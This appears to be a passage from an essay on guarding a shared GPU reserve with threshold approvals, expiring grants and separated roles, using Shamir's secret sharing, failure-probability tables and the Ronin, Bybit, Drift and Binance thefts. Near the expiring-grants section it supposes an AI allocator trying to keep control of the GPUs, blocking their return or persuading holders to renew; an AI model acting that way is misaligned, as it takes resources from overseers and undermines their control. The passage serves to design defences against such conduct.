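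In Shamir's example, the secret is the key that signs a company's checks. Each executive carries a card with one piece of the key, and a signing device accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs, and destroys the copy. An intruder who controls the device could keep the key once it is rebuilt. Threshold signatures avoid this risk because each holder uses a piece of the key to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into a valid signature without anybody assembling the key.

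A simpler method, called multisignature, gives each holder an ordinary key and has the system count valid signatures. Cryptocurrency companies often use it, and it would suit a GPU pool too. The program that moves the GPUs would reject any order with fewer than three signatures.

### The odds of capture and of a frozen reserve

If each of m holders independently has a probability p of being compromised during a year, and it takes t of them to release anything, the chance of capture is

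P(capture) = Σ C(m, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(m−j), summed from j = t to m.

The reserve is frozen when too few holders are available to reach t, meaning that at least m − t + 1 of them are away. If each is unavailable a fraction u of the time, then

P(frozen) = Σ C(m, j) × u^j × (1 − u)^(m−j), summed from j = m − t + 1 to m.

With p at 2% and u at 5%, both made up, the formulas give:

| Holders needed | Chance of capture per year | Share of time frozen |
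|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 0.7% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.38% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00008% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0000003% | 23% |

Requiring three of five holders to agree is better than having a single holder on both measures. Shamir notes that giving every member of a group a veto can paralyze it, and the last row shows how severe this would be. With three of five, the pool is frozen for about ten hours a year, too little to give teams much reason to keep their own GPUs.

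The 0.008% figure assumes that the holders fail independently. Suppose a tenth of each holder's 2% comes from a fault that all five share, such as a tampered update to their login system. That common-cause failure alone captures the pool in 0.2% of years, about 26 times the 0.008%. Adding holders doesn't help, because the same fault would compromise nine as easily as five. Shared faults can also freeze the pool. If the login system is down for one day a year, it freezes the pool 0.27% of the time, more than twice as often as all the holders' separate absences do.

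So once an organization has three of five, it should spend its next hour of effort looking for what the five have in common.

### Nine keys and one company

Ronin is a network built for the video game *Axie Infinity*. To withdraw coins through its bridge to the Ethereum network, a user needed signatures from five of nine validators, the computers that approve transfers. In March 2022, thieves used five validators' keys to take 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a coin tied to the dollar.

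*Back to Building*, Ronin's post-mortem on the theft, reports that the game's developer, Sky Mavis, controlled four of the nine validators. A fifth belonged to Axie DAO, an organization tied to the game. In November 2021, when a surge of users was overloading the network, Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. The attackers tricked one Sky Mavis employee, got into the company's systems, and could then produce all five signatures.

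If nine independent holders each have a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year, the formula puts the chance of an intruder capturing five that year at about one in 2.7 million. The actual chance was that of breaking into one company, Sky Mavis. Even if Sky Mavis had given up the old permission, an intruder there would have needed only one more of the five remaining validators, and the chance that at least one of five is compromised in a given year is 9.6%. Risk estimates should therefore count the separate organizations an intruder has to defeat.

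Sky Mavis first announced that it would require eight of nine signatures (Fortune, 2022). If each validator were unavailable 5% of the time, that rule would freeze the funds about 7% of the time, up from 0.003% under the old rule. Validators are servers, and probably fail much less than 5% of the time. But if a GPU pool were frozen 7% of the time, each of the sixteen teams would have reason to keep about 7 GPUs of its own, or 112 altogether, nearly as many as the pool holds. In its post-mortem, Sky Mavis later planned to expand to 21 validators within three months, which helps if other organizations run the new ones.

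### Signers who approved the wrong thing

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit required at least three people to approve a transfer out of its main offline wallet. In February 2025, the signers approved what looked like a routine internal transfer, and Bybit lost more than $1.4 billion. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain that the attackers had altered the website on which the signers reviewed transfers. The signers had unknowingly authorized a transaction that gave the attackers control of the wallet.

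The website belonged to a supplier, Safe. DL News reported in *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* that investigators from the security company Sygnia traced the malicious code to Safe's systems and found no break-in at Bybit. All the signatures were genuine, so the attackers didn't need to steal any signer's key. A count of compromised holders would have found none, and requiring five signers instead of three would not have prevented the theft if all five had relied on the same website.

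People usually sign such transfers on a separate hardware device, which gave the signers a second source of information, but Communications of the ACM reports that they approved without checking the full details there. It would be unfair to put much of the blame on them, because Rivas and colleagues show that the genuine and altered requests looked similar on such devices, with the important part in code that people can't read. Bybit had also properly approved a transaction of the same unusual type a month earlier, they show. They recommend assuming that people will sometimes sign without checking. Their remedies include a simpler wallet whose requests people can read and an internal service that compares each transaction with a fixed policy.

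For a GPU pool, each holder should therefore see the order through software that the allocator doesn't run. The holder's own program would read the exact instruction that the machines will carry out and display its details, such as "60 GPUs to team 4 until Friday at 18:00". If the allocator instead prepares one summary for all five holders, whoever controls the allocator can deceive them all by falsifying that summary.

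### Old approvals and open services

The crypto exchange Drift required two of the five members of its security council to approve any administrative action. In 2026, attackers got two members to sign transactions in advance without realizing what the transactions did. Transactions on Solana, the network Drift runs on, normally expire after about 90 seconds, but these used a feature that keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely, according to *Drift Protocol Exploit*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The Record reports that the attackers set up the theft on March 23 and executed the transactions on April 1. They then had enough control to remove the withdrawal limits.

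Approvals without an expiry date let an attacker collect signatures one at a time. Suppose each of five holders has a 2% chance per year of signing something harmful by mistake, and any two signatures are enough. If approvals never expire, the chance that an attacker has two signatures after ten years is about 23%. If they expire after a day, the two mistakes must happen within a day of each other, and the ten-year chance drops to about 0.02%. These numbers hold only if the mistakes are unrelated. Drift's attackers targeted both signers in one campaign, so a short expiry would have made the theft harder but not impossible. Shamir saw a similar problem with the pieces of a secret and suggested replacing them often, since old pieces don't combine with new ones.

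Drift's case is also a reason to make raising a limit harder than approving a release. If three of five holders can release 40 GPUs, raising the limit above 40 should require four holders and perhaps a day's delay.

The Binance theft shows that an organization can keep its keys safe and still lose the assets they control. A day after the theft, Binance's *Security Incident Update* reported no evidence that any private key had leaked. *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the attackers got the exchange's signing service to sign an authorization that gave one of their programs partial control of a Binance wallet. Splitting the key into five pieces would not have prevented this if the service had assembled the pieces for any request it received.

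Binance then had to work out how to revoke such authorizations during the theft, and said it lost valuable time doing so (Greig, 2026, *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft*). An organization can write and rehearse that procedure in advance.

These cases don't show how often shared authority fails, because most foiled attempts don't make the news. Investigators also blame all four thefts on North Korean hackers, who are unusually determined. Greig reports that Binance had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts in 2026, so a 2% yearly chance per holder would be far too low for a target like that. Most GPU pools are less tempting, but the weaknesses in these cases (a leftover permission, a shared screen, an approval with no end date) are ordinary.

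### Different parties to propose, release and audit

Separating roles requires no extra GPUs. In the running example, the AI allocator could propose releases, a group of holders could authorize them, and an auditor could read the machines' own records but not move any GPUs. The program that moves the GPUs has to enforce this division by requiring both a proposal and an authorization. Otherwise, whoever authorizes releases could also initiate them, and would still control all 120 GPUs.

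An auditor can't prevent a theft but can limit how long it lasts. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large outflows. It learned of the theft six days later, after a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether, according to Ronin's *Community Alert*. If an intruder took all 120 GPUs for six days, the organization would lose 17,280 GPU-hours. An auditor who compared authorized releases with actual use every hour could cut the loss to a few hundred GPU-hours, provided the figures came directly from the machines and someone had the power to act on a mismatch.

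### What changes when the reserve is compute

Custody of compute is mostly about how long access lasts, because an intruder who takes control of GPUs can use them only until the owner cuts off access. The machines stay where they were, whereas stolen coins are gone unless someone manages to freeze them. The owner still can't undo what the intruder did in the meantime, such as copying a model.

A grant that expires is the most useful tool. Suppose the allocator's credential for the 120 GPUs works for 24 hours and then needs renewal by three of five holders. If an intruder steals it at a random moment and the holders refuse to renew it, the intruder has an average of 12 hours left, or 1,440 GPU-hours. With a one-hour credential, the average is 60 GPU-hours. No holder can approve renewals every hour, day and night, so the holders might authorize a week's budget and have software issue hourly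 credentials within it. They would then need a quick way to cancel the budget before the week ends.

Expiring grants also help if the allocator tries to keep control of the reserve. If its credential is permanent, people have to take the GPUs back, and the allocator may be able to stop them. If its grant expires, the GPUs return unless the holders renew it, so the allocator would need three new approvals to keep them. It could still try to persuade the holders that letting the grant lapse would be a disaster, which might be true if every team depends on the pool.

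However, expiring grants make a freeze more serious. Normally, a frozen pool can't make new releases, but jobs on GPUs it has already released continue. With expiring grants, those jobs also stop when their grants run out. Holders can reduce this risk by renewing early. If they may renew a 24-hour grant at any time in its last 12 hours, only an absence of 12 hours or more can interrupt the work.

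Much of this exists already. Cloud companies offer temporary credentials that expire within minutes or hours, and Ai2's time-limited protection for running jobs applies the same principle. The time limit has to apply to running jobs as well as to the login, because jobs may continue after a credential expires, as they do at Runway after a quota cut.

Separate cloud accounts are the natural way to build separate pools. Four accounts with 60 GPUs each and four different administrators fit the third row of the table of pools. But companies usually group their accounts under one parent account for billing and security, and an administrator of the parent can often gain control of the rest. Using two cloud providers removes that link but makes the GPUs harder to share, because a team's data and software may be with one provider when the GPUs it needs are with the other.

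Software for shared authority is also available, although it rarely guards GPUs directly. Vault, a widely used program for storing passwords and keys, uses Shamir's method to split its unlocking key into five pieces by default, any three of which can unlock it. Once unlocked, Vault answers authorized requests by itself until someone locks it or it restarts. An organization that kept its GPU credentials there would need three people to open the store, but not to approve each release. To require several people's approval for each release, it would have to build the signature check into the program that assigns the GPUs.

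A stricter version would build the check into the chips. Researchers have proposed AI chips that stop working, or slow down, unless they receive a fresh license signed by designated parties, and such a license could require several signatures. The proposals are mostly meant to enforce export controls and international agreements, with governments among the signers, but the same mechanism could guard a company's reserve. An intruder with full control of the scheduling software still couldn't use the GPUs for long.

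Today's advanced chips have some of the necessary features. They can check that their built-in software carries the manufacturer's signature, and some can prove their identity to a remote computer. These checks don't show whether three of the owner's five holders approved a job, and no chip on sale is publicly known to require that approval. A licensing chip would also add a powerful new party, the manufacturer, which could remove the license check if it can replace the built-in software. If the licensing system failed, every chip that relied on it would stop at about the same time.

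### AI systems as holders

AI systems could hold some of the keys. They can respond at night, when people are reluctant to, and can read the full usage records for every order. But giving keys to five copies of one model is close to giving them all to a single holder, for the same reasons that copies make poor separate allocators or reviewers.

Partial overlap also matters, and how much depends on the threshold. Suppose again that control requires three of five holders, and that a fault at one AI vendor has a 0.2% yearly chance of compromising every holder that uses its models. If three holders use them, the fault alone is enough to give attackers the pool, so the yearly chance of capture is at least 0.2%. If only two use them, attackers must also compromise one of the other three, so the fault adds about 0.012 percentage points to the yearly chance, for a total of roughly 0.02%.

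Fewer than t holders should therefore depend on any one vendor, cloud account, login system or source of figures. A vendor can also freeze a reserve by withdrawing a model or shipping a faulty update. When three of five holders must agree, a freeze again requires three holders to fail, but when four must agree, two failures are enough.

Shamir's method can give some holders more pieces than others, which is one way to keep people in charge. Suppose two people get two pieces each, three AI holders get one each, and a release needs four of the seven pieces. The AI holders have only three pieces, so they can't release anything without a person. They can't block a release either, because the two people have four. One person and two AI holders can also act, which covers nights when only one person is on call.

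If all three AI holders use the same vendor, with a 0.2% chance of a shared fault, the yearly chance of capture under this rule is about 0.05%, mostly because intruders could compromise both people. The chance would be about 0.21% if any three of the same five holders could release GPUs. At 5% unavailability, the pool is frozen about 0.3% of the time, or 28 hours a year, and keeping it that low requires both people to be reachable at nearly all hours.
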